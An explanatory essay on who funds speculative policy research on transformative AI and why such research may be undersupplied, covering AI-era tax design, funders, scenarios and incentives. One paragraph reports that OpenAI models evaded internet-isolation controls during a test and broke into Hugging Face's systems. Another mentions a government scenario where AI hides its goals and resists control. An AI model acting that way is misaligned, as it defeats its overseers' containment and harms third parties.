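# Funding and Justifying Speculative Policy Research on Transformative AI

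## What policy research on transformative AI is, and who pays for it

Policy research on transformative AI is the study of what governments and other institutions should do about AI systems powerful enough to radically change the economy or the distribution of political power. Most of it is meant to prepare for events that have not happened. Economists, lawyers and political scientists do this research at universities, think tanks and a few dedicated institutes. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies fund it.

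One question of this kind is how to tax an economy in which people do little of the work. Rich countries rely heavily on taxes on wages and, to a lesser extent, on consumption. If machines did nearly all paid work, governments would lose their main source of revenue just as more people came to need public help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) try to work out how a government should respond in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a Brookings Institution working paper.

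Korinek and Lockwood start from a textbook description of the economy, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A productivity and α the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Wages make up the remaining share, 1 − α, so a wage tax can never raise more than that share of output, and this limit approaches zero as α approaches one. They would then rely on a consumption tax. They prove that a constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already hold, both at rate τ/(1+τ). A 25 per cent consumption tax matches a 20 per cent tax on both. A consumption tax therefore still raises money after wages have shrunk, and since it falls equally on spending now and spending later, it gives nobody a reason to save less.

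In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of what the economy makes and also absorb a growing share of it for purposes that never reach a human consumer, so a tax on human spending fails too. Whatever people take from the stock of AI capital this year cannot grow for next year. In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood then sort existing proposals by stage. Taxes on tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use, suit the first stage if they fall on final consumers. Taxes on computing power would discourage investment in the first stage and belong mainly to the second. Before either stage begins, governments could set up sovereign wealth funds that hold shares in AI companies.

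### The terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky defines it by the size of the effect, however the AI produces it, so surveillance technology that changed civilisation on that scale would count even if most people kept their jobs.

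Other writers define transformative AI differently. Korinek and Lockwood require machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, requires only AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and deliberately sets the threshold below a change as large as the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it. Because of this confusion, two experts can give very different odds of "transformative AI" arriving by some date even when they expect the same developments.

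Policy research is work that analyses, designs or tests rules, institutions and public spending. It differs from technical research on AI systems, such as finding ways to make a model follow instructions reliably, but the two sometimes overlap. For example, a rule that relies on inspectors verifying what a data centre is doing requires technical research into whether they can. Advocacy is work to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy. Korinek and Lockwood did policy research when they compared taxes, while a campaigner who used their paper to press a finance minister for a higher consumption tax would be doing advocacy. Funders and researchers can reasonably classify drafting a bill as either.

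Policy research is speculative when its value depends on a future AI scenario that may not happen. Such research can still be rigorous. The tax paper uses ordinary public finance algebra, but most of its advice has little use if most income still comes from human work. Korinek and Lockwood concede that this could happen, since demand for some human-made goods and services may hold up. They study the case where most income no longer comes from human work because existing tax advice would need the most rethinking there.

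*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) also examines what automation does to tax revenue, but it is much less speculative. It uses a model fitted to European Union accounts for 2023 and assumes that machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but the budget deficit still widens by nearly one per cent of value added, provided that public services expand as people demand more of them. A finance ministry could use that result even if AI turned out to be a fairly modest technology.

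### How funders reason about value

Funders deciding whether to pay for a more speculative study usually reason in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that wages collapse as a share of income, a 1 per cent chance that a given study leads a government facing this collapse to make better choices, and a gain of $1 billion from those choices. The expected value of the study is 0.10 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $1 million, although the study will almost certainly achieve nothing.

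The result depends on every guessed input. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it above 1 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the study in the calculation above is worth $100,000.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If there was an even chance that another economist would have written an equally useful study in time, the funder should credit the grant with half the study's value. This is one reason funders look for neglected problems, which receive little money and labour relative to their importance. The first few people to work on a question tend to find the most useful results, and they are less likely to duplicate someone else's work.

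A theory of change is the series of steps by which a project is supposed to produce its effect. For the tax study, officials in a finance ministry might read it and prepare a reform of consumption tax, which the government of the day would adopt when wage-tax revenue falls some years later. Writing the steps down shows which ones are weak. In this case, the officials may well have changed jobs before the revenue falls.

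There is also an economic reason to expect markets alone to fund too little of this work. A published study fits the economic definition of a public good well, since one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily exclude those who have not paid. Suppose a study costs $1 million and would be worth $100,000 to each of fifty governments. Their combined gain of $5 million would justify the study, but no single government gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. Future generations, who may gain the most, cannot pay at all. Dafoe similarly writes that a question is more likely to be neglected if its answer does not "directly and exclusively" add to one actor's profit or power, as with many long-term or global issues.

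The argument applies equally to research on malaria or earthquakes, and societies have found ways to pay for much of that through taxes, universities and charity. Whether total funding for policy research on transformative AI is still too low is therefore an empirical question that the argument can't settle alone. The argument also doesn't cover every study, since a company that wants a particular rule has a strong private reason to pay for research that supports it.

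### Where the field came from

Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Dafoe published his research agenda in August 2018 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that leaders of governments and firms were asking for guidance, while scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible".

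He divided the missing work into three parts and compared them to building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI can do and when, much as a builder needs to know the strength and price of steel. Research on AI politics covers what firms, governments and publics want and how their rivalry might hurt them all. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the city's master plan. He advised researchers to choose questions that were important, neglected and tractable, but declined to rank them.

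Dedicated institutes formed over the following years with money from a few philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*, a grant notice, also lists a general support grant, meaning money not tied to a particular project, to Dafoe's former centre, now called GovAI. Open Philanthropy also made a gift to the RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation, whose president put the money into its Technology and Security Policy Center.

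Policy research on transformative AI is no longer negligible, at least on tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews the literature, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals ranging from a universal basic income to permits for robots. But according to the first review, scholars had not systematically matched taxes to the particular harms AI might cause.

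### Who pays, and what they want

Five kinds of payer support the research, and they want different things from it.

- Specialist AI-risk funders want work that makes a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, asked each applicant for a theory of change to that end.
- General foundations want AI work that serves a cause they already support. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry files a 2026 grant for scientists' dialogues on AI safety under democracy, rights and governance. The grant pays for meetings, not research.
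- Governments pay mainly through research councils, which want scholarship that other scholars rate highly. Poland's National Science Center paid for the survey by Growiec and colleagues under a grant whose title asks whether artificial general intelligence will bring "Extinction or Cornucopia".
- AI companies and their foundations want research on the problems their products raise, and sometimes on their own ideas. Applicants for OpenAI's *Industrial policy grants* must name the OpenAI proposal that their work will develop, evaluate or challenge.
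- Universities want publications and teaching, and they largely leave the choice of question to the researcher whose salary they pay.

Specialist funders disagree about which dangers deserve the money. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invites projects to stop a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, a problem Longview calls important and neglected. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving grants, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn favours efforts to restrict AI through liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, while the Swiss foundation Macroscopic cares about misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

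A question can fit none of these categories. Coefficient Giving's governance call excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, so a paper on consumption tax would have been unlikely to qualify. Other sources of funding have begun to appear. In June 2026, Deena Mousa, who works on global health at Coefficient Giving, launched a call for research on health and economic outcomes in a world transformed by AI. She observed that global health philanthropy had until then assumed a future fairly continuous with the past. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects.

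Funding from AI companies is a concern because good policy research may recommend rules that would cost those companies a lot of money. OpenAI's terms allow grantees to attack its proposals but make those proposals the starting point. Some people in the field try to keep their distance from AI companies, or at least disclose their connections. Korinek and Lockwood note in their paper that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the firms its policy grants might affect.

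People hold three competing views about what the field needs. Some think the world has too little of this research. They can cite a premise of the Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality*, that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI and so cannot wait until it arrives. Others think the shortage is in advocacy. *The bottleneck is political will not research* says that most of the influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Still others think the scenarios are too uncertain to act on. *How I Approach AI Policy* takes this view and opposes planning policy around the guessed effects of breakthroughs that have not happened.

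## Which research questions count as speculative

A policy research question can be treated as clearly speculative if it meets three conditions: the answer depends on AI capabilities or effects that do not yet exist, there is little direct data, and no agency or interest group yet has a decision or duty that depends on the answer. Many questions meet only one or two of these conditions and are speculative to a lesser degree. Depending on a guess about the future is not enough to make a question speculative, because almost all policy research does so. The third condition matters most for funding, because an agency that needs an answer will usually pay someone to find it.

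A distant time horizon does not by itself make a research question speculative. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, projects tax revenue fifty years ahead. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that fuel duty will shrink to 0.1 per cent of GDP by about 2045 as drivers switch to electric cars. A tax base would nearly disappear, as some economists fear wages will. But electric cars are already on the road, forecasters have long records of fuel receipts, and the government has announced a mileage charge on electric cars from April 2028. Research on that charge therefore meets none of the three conditions.

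Some questions sound futuristic but aren't speculative. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond complains that lawmakers have no coherent definition of an autonomous humanoid robot that would exclude a Roomba vacuum. (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank.) The robots exist and legislators want to regulate them, so defining them is ordinary legal drafting. Hammond also warns that AI agents working on government systems could have "secret loyalties" to someone else. This question is harder to classify because officials must already decide which agents to let in, but a secret loyalty that works as intended leaves very little data.

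The question of whether AI systems can suffer is even harder to classify, because nobody knows whether the first condition holds. If an existing system already has experiences that matter morally, the effect is present, but researchers have no agreed way to detect it.

### The main groups of questions

One group of questions concerns who receives the income that machines earn and how a state funds itself once wages shrink. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "grand challenges" for economists. Three are familiar economic topics: growth, innovation and income distribution. The others concern who makes decisions, economic rivalry between countries, how information spreads, the dangers of AI, people's well-being and the course of the transition. Tax policy is relevant to at least four of the nine, since a tax on AI capital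 would affect growth, innovation, income distribution and how quickly firms replace workers.

The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a structured collection of policy proposals, from help after near-term job losses to responses for a world in which human labour has permanently lost its economic power. The Trust, which works on spreading the economic benefits of transformative AI, argues that AI's capabilities and risks have received much more attention than concrete policy responses, and that governments have no plan for large-scale displacement. A collection like this can show a finance ministry its options, but someone still has to cost them and draft the law.

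Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, has looked for tax policies that work across many scenarios. A fellow on the project summarised its findings in a reader's comment on Transformer, an AI policy publication. The fellow said robot taxes were among the worst policies in most scenarios, because officials would have to decide what counts as a robot and whether automation caused a particular layoff. The fellow also wrote that almost nobody had modelled the economics of transformative AI, with Korinek and Lockwood among the few exceptions.

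The second group is concentration of power, AI welfare and space governance, all of which are on the philosopher William MacAskill's list of problems that advanced AI would raise. Concentration of power includes practical questions of institutional design, such as who inspects an AI agent for hidden loyalties before a ministry uses it. On AI welfare, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund have invited applied work on the potential consciousness, sentience and moral status of AI systems, and offered to fund new organisations as well as academic projects. Space governance covers who may own and control what machines build beyond Earth. Hammond thinks AI could radically accelerate manufacturing in orbit and the growth of settlements elsewhere. Of the three topics, space governance most clearly meets every condition, because the industry it would govern barely exists.

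International agreements form a third group. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from Astralis Foundation, offered about $10 million and had a deadline of 23 October 2026. It concerned middle powers such as the UK, Japan, the Netherlands and Canada. Astralis reasons that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade, that the first will almost certainly come from the United States or China, and that whoever controls them could hold power nobody else can check. Middle powers still have some bargaining strength, because they supply parts of the chip industry and could serve as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the United States and China.

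Astralis sorted the work it wanted under five headings: recognising the stakes, building leverage, using leverage to make AI safer, helping the great powers coordinate, and growing the field. Some of this work is more speculative than the rest. A trade ministry can already use a study of its country's place in the chip supply chain, but a study of how Swiss or Singaporean inspectors would verify limits on advanced AI is useful only if the United States and China agree to such limits.

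The last group asks which AI futures are plausible and how each could go wrong. Researchers call the second question threat modelling. Convergence Analysis published a research agenda in 2024 built on scenario planning. Its researchers planned to collect published AI scenarios, identify the parameters on which they differ, and combine these into new scenarios. They would then judge proposed strategies by how well each performs across the whole set. They preferred this to relying on forecasts because people with strong forecasting records and specialists had debated the risk of human extinction for months in a tournament, and their estimates failed to converge. The tournament's results were published in July 2023. Convergence also warns that vivid accounts of powerful AI in its own work might attract investment to the systems it worries about.

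Coefficient Giving's governance call divided the field differently, into six subject areas: technical AI governance, policy development, frontier company policy, international AI governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. Two of these are almost identical to groups above. The other four mostly describe kinds of work, so a project on concentration of power might fit under law or policy development.

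The call also covered work that is hardly speculative. Its frontier company policy area included incident reporting and third-party audits, which AI companies could adopt now. Tax, AI welfare and space governance had no subject area of their own. Coefficient Giving would consider exceptional proposals from outside the six areas, but its rule about catastrophic risk still applied. It has since included some of the economic questions in a separate call, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, whose examples include technical help for emerging economies facing labour market disruption.

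### An income tax under three scenarios

The UK government, for example, relies heavily on taxing pay. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's long-term baseline, wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP and total tax at about 38 per cent. The average effective tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, so taxes on pay raise 0.46 × 40, or 18.4 per cent of GDP, nearly half the total. Each percentage point of GDP that moves from wages to profits costs the government 0.46 − 0.27 = 0.19 per cent of GDP.

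The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sketches three cases: slow adoption, rapid job loss and near-total automation.

In the slow case, which the Office calls Slow Burn, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030 and mostly replaces junior jobs. The wage share and revenue both hold steady. The government mainly needs ordinary forecasts, plus a reliable early measure of whether wages are starting to fall as a share of income. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from under 0.1 to 0.8.

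It also needs to know how much of any extra growth it can spend. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, modelled a somewhat stronger boost to US growth of half a percentage point a year, with no loss of jobs. After thirty years, federal debt is lower than the official projection by 39 per cent of GDP. But about 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than national income. Congress has historically let most such spending keep up, so much of the reduction in debt could disappear.

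The rapid job loss scenario resembles the Office's Transformation Economy. In this scenario, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029, firms replace a large share of their office staff within about a year, and most of the profits go overseas. The OBR has modelled a fall in wages and salaries from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP. Multiplying that 20-point fall by 0.19 gives a revenue loss of 3.8 per cent of GDP.

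That figure is mild partly because the OBR assumes that the fall takes 45 years and that existing taxes capture all the extra profit. If all the extra profit escaped UK tax, the same arithmetic gives a loss of 20 × 0.46, or 9.2 points of GDP, about a quarter of all tax revenue. But the OBR also holds GDP at its baseline level, which leaves out any extra revenue from faster growth. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut US deficits by about 5 points of GDP by 2036, although side effects such as longer lives and support for displaced workers could offset more than half of that. So it isn't certain that rapid automation would hurt the budget.

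In this case the government needs more than forecasts. It needs draft legislation that it can pass quickly, both to support people who lose their jobs and to tax profits that multinationals book abroad. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a way to tax those profits. It builds on an existing international plan, under which the countries where a very large multinational has its customers may tax a quarter of its profits above a 10 per cent margin. The Trust suggests gradually raising that share, perhaps to a half, and raising the plan's 15 per cent minimum tax rate until the most profitable firms pay a higher rate than ordinary ones. It concedes that firms might split themselves up to avoid the higher rates. A worse problem for the UK is that the profit-sharing part of the plan has stalled over American objections, and the minimum rate will not apply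 to American multinationals. In the Transformation Economy, those are the firms most likely to earn these profits.

Near-total automation corresponds to the Office's Take-Off scenario, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If wages fell to nothing and the OBR's tax rates stayed the same, tax revenue would fall by 7.6 points of GDP if the government could tax all profits, and by 18.4 points if it could tax none of the extra profit. These estimates are crude, since neither rate would stay the same through such a large change. Still, they suggest that the government's ability to tax profits would matter more than the disappearance of wages.

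This research has to revisit tax theory. Economists now advise governments to tax most goods at the same rate, largely because of a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. They proved that, under fairly broad conditions, a government can redistribute more efficiently with a progressive tax on earnings than with special taxes on luxuries such as yachts. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the case for this advice is much weaker when there are hardly any earnings to tax, so governments may return to taxing different goods at different rates. Researchers would also have to design payments that replace wages for most of the population. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

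A policy is robust if it does acceptably well across many scenarios. The table shows how five measures discussed by Korinek and Lockwood or Dynan and colleagues would do in each of the three cases.

| Measure | Slow adoption | Rapid job loss | Near-total automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and retraining | Helps a small number of people | Helps many, if there are new jobs | Little use |
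| Better collection of consumption taxes | Some extra revenue | Replaces part of the lost wage tax | Main tax while people do most of the consuming |
| Taxes on rents | Limited revenue, little economic harm | More revenue | More revenue still |
| Public shareholdings | An ordinary investment | Public receives some of the profits | Possibly a large source of public income |
| Taxes on computing power or robots | Discourage investment | Discourage investment | May be necessary |

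Consumption taxes, taxes on rents and public shareholdings work in every column, but each has a weakness. Consumption taxes eventually fail if AI systems use most of what the economy produces for their own purposes. Rents are returns above what an investor needed to invest, such as the income from unimproved land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset. Taxing them doesn't discourage anything useful, but it is hard to tell a rent from a fair reward for taking a risk. Public shareholdings can lose money, as they would in Slow Burn if a government bought heavily into AI companies the year before the AI market falls in 2028.

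The last reservation is a good reason to begin small. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner recommend that the government buy a modest amount of shares now and offer limited wage insurance and training, so that a later government could expand whichever proved necessary. Korinek and Lockwood suggest windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share any exceptional profits.

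### How the boundary moves

A question can stop being speculative before the scenario it concerns occurs. In November 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond explained that chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic when the programme began in April 2023, but AI systems now make important mathematical discoveries in an afternoon. He reserves "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. He thinks the subject has gone from "speculative futurism" to a matter of national readiness.

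The change of name mostly concerns the first condition. Capabilities that were hypothetical in 2023 now exist, so research on AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, addresses a current problem. Not every question under the new heading has necessarily become as current, since the programme also covers civilisations beyond Earth.

In Britain, government departments now need answers to questions about AI's future. The Government Office for Science first wrote AI scenarios in 2023. Its staff took five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and had experts vote for the five most informative. Departments have since used the scenarios to test their policies. The June 2026 edition treats job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and the Office wants the whole government to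 plan from the same set of scenarios.

In one of the scenarios, AI systems hide their goals and resist human control, so the subject is now part of the work of ordinary civil servants. But the scenarios are more a starting point for research than a substitute for it. The Office gives no probabilities and deliberately leaves out anything the UK government might do in response, so a department that wants to know which policy to adopt has to work that out itself or find someone who has already done so.

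Tax questions have moved in a similar way. When OBR staff described a scenario with a falling wage share in July 2026, they cited Korinek and Lockwood, as well as a Windfall Trust paper on the tax risks of AI that displaces labour. They called the scenario highly stylised and placed it at the upper end of the published range. Labour's share of UK income has been broadly stable since the mid-1980s, so the first two conditions still hold. But an official body with a duty to report on fiscal risks now needs at least a rough answer.

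The United States is less far along. Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign that Congress was grappling with what AI would do to federal taxes and spending. Interest groups have been quicker. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) wrote in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, that people increasingly call on lawmakers to use the tax system against AI's harms. The Tax Foundation, another policy group, opposes a special tax on AI and thinks it is misguided to design policy now on the assumption that extreme disruption is imminent. Both groups already need research on an AI tax to argue their positions, though Congress does not yet need it to write a budget.

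## The case that this research is undersupplied

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. They offered no policies or forecasts, but asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start working out the economics of transformative AI now. Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the present situation to driving in fog, and another, Erik Brynjolfsson, said that "AI capabilities are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications".

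Economists who call for more economics research stand to benefit from it, so their signatures are weak evidence on their own. Daron Acemoglu's is somewhat stronger evidence, since he has long been sceptical of claims about AI and productivity. But the better argument is about why the usual funders of research would neglect this subject. Proponents argue that politicians get little credit for preparing, that universities reward other work, that AI companies have little reason to study limits on themselves, and that politicians lose interest before a good proposal can be written.

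### What voters reward

The usual evidence on politicians comes from American floods, fires and storms. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared votes with federal disaster spending in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They estimated whether the president's party did better in a county after three years of higher spending, allowing for disaster damage, the party's previous vote, the national mood in each election and lasting differences between counties.

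Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending one more dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and left the public about $4 billion better off. The $4 billion figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average one.

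Healy and Malhotra found little support for the explanation that politicians ignore whatever falls after the next election. Even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes, and voters responded about as much to three years of relief spending as to spending in the final year alone. The form of the spending did matter, since relief gained votes when it reached people as direct payments but not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris.

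This is arguably a worse problem for AI policy research than short-sightedness would be. A study of consumption tax gives voters no direct payment, so it would win few votes even if wages were certain to collapse before the next election.

Voters don't seem hostile to preparation, though. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 Americans by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg. When asked to choose, 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. Most also wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. The two findings are compatible, because people can favour flood defences without knowing which politician paid for them. Publicity might help politicians get credit for prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, then in power, did 1.9 points better in counties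 that had joined a prominent federal preparedness programme, though other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

The electoral argument probably applies most strongly to expensive preparations, such as a large inspectorate for AI companies. A ministry can pay for a single study without asking voters, though it may have no political reason to commission one.

### What universities and companies reward

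George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that economics rewards "hard" work and so neglects important problems that are difficult to study with "hard" methods. *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (Noy and Noy, 2022) applies this general argument to research on the long-term future, including the risks of AI.

Almost all academic economics can be sorted into theory, estimates of cause and effect, and models that combine the two. Estimating cause and effect usually requires a very large dataset, and most such datasets start in the 1980s or 1990s and cover rich countries. Economists rarely publish forecasts of important trends. An article in one of five leading journals does far more for a career than a book, a policy report or a highly speculative paper. Nobody has data on an economy without wages, so a young economist who wants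 a permanent job has good reason not to study one.

*Sci-fi economics* makes a similar complaint about an influential study of call centre workers who had access to an AI tool. Economists can publish such a study because it covers events that have already happened, but it reveals little about how AI will reorganise whole occupations over the next 5 to 15 years. Growiec, whose survey of redistribution proposals appeared in 2026, titled a post "Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare" and called for a new mainstream journal.

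Joel Becker, a former academic economist who blogs as joelbkr, thinks that newcomers could reach the frontier quickly because the field is so shallow. In *Economists, mobilize* he puts three questions above all others: how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how soon something like superintelligence would follow, and what policy should do in light of both. He thinks it is much less important to study how past AI systems affected workers. So even someone who thinks the field is badly undersupplied may want less of some kinds of AI research.

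The academic argument has limits. Korinek and Lockwood could write their tax paper without data from the future because it is theory. But theorists get more credit for general results than for work on one country's institutions, and Noy and Noy give China's regulation of AI research as an example of a context too narrow to attract them. The shortage is therefore probably worse for detailed institutional design than for abstract models. Noy and Noy also accept that the norms exist for good reasons, and their evidence is about economics, whereas political scientists and sociologists give more credit for books and case studies.

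AI companies have money and the best information about their own systems, but they have weaker reasons to study how governments should restrain them. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, in the Institute for Law & AI essay *Radical Optionality*, observe that for-profit companies put their shareholders first and that the law often requires them to. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that companies disclose evidence selectively. Because regulation is one way to get evidence, a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates can make that evidence harder to get.

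In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, judged that existing state laws were unlikely to compel a fuller account. Outsiders who want to design better rules must rely on what the two companies choose to publish.

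Companies do have some reason to support this work. Winter and Bullock report that some leading AI companies have asked for mandatory audits, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested a larger role for the US government's AI testing centre. A company may welcome a rule that it already meets or that also binds its rivals, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of when a government should force it to stop training a model.

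### Preparing before the uncertainty resolves

*Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, is an argument for preparing even though nobody knows what transformative AI will look like. It has four premises:

- Transformative AI could really arrive within ten years.
- Its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, as is the best way to handle them.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
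- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first premise. They conclude from the second that governments should avoid detailed rules for now. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have needed to pass another to fix the threshold.

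The third premise means governments can't leave everything to the market indefinitely, and the fourth means they should start with whatever takes longest. Winter and Bullock recommend hiring experts, requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models and letting agencies update legal definitions. These steps would be useful in many futures and would barely slow AI development. If a government waits for an emergency, it may regulate clumsily because it lacks staff and information.

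Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount on this work. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being useless, the other 5 per cent would justify its cost a thousand times over. That requires success to be worth 20,000 times the cost, since 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000. A $100 million programme would have to produce a gain of $2 trillion if it succeeded. AI on the scale of the industrial revolution could involve sums that large, but the programme itself would have to make a $2 trillion difference, and Winter and Bullock don't estimate how much difference one programme would make. Their argument would work with a much lower figure, because at the same odds the programme breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost.

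Officials may also misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the rest.

The essay's case for government capacity is only partly a case for funding more research. Someone has to work out what companies should report and how an agency should define an advanced model. But if predictions about technology are as unreliable as Winter and Bullock believe, a detailed plan for one future will probably be wasted. Their argument supports research on policies that would work in many possible futures, and on the institutions that would carry them out.

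### How long a proposal takes

Political interest in AI safety can disappear quickly. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris summit of early 2025, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. She recommends drafting blueprints for regulation while regulation is politically impossible, so that they are ready when interest returns. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* attributes most policy changes that were previously outside the acceptable range to advocates who skilfully exploit a crisis. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that the content of crisis laws comes almost entirely from proposals already written.

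Interest can return just as quickly. A press report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website says that six members of the US House, from both parties, proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful AI models within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. That was too little time to do much original research.

How long such interest lasts is less clear. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign that even a disaster on that scale makes preparation popular only for a while. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the true fall was probably smaller.

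One response is to plan for the crisis itself. In early 2026 a policy specialist who posts as davekasten wrote a memo, *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*. The title refers to the last weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic took over politics. He observes that many people in AI policy expect a crisis to make their best ideas possible, but have no plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they know. He argues that in past crises officials had no time to think and fell back on what they had already studied or done.

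He wants every AI organisation to choose the one to three crises most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, and to write a detailed list of tasks for each. Staff should update the lists twice a year. They should also ask what they will wish they had done before each crisis, such as getting to know the aides who advise the relevant congressional committees. He warns that an organisation that declares a crisis too early will damage the credibility of everyone else. He admits in the memo that he had not finished a plan for his own job.

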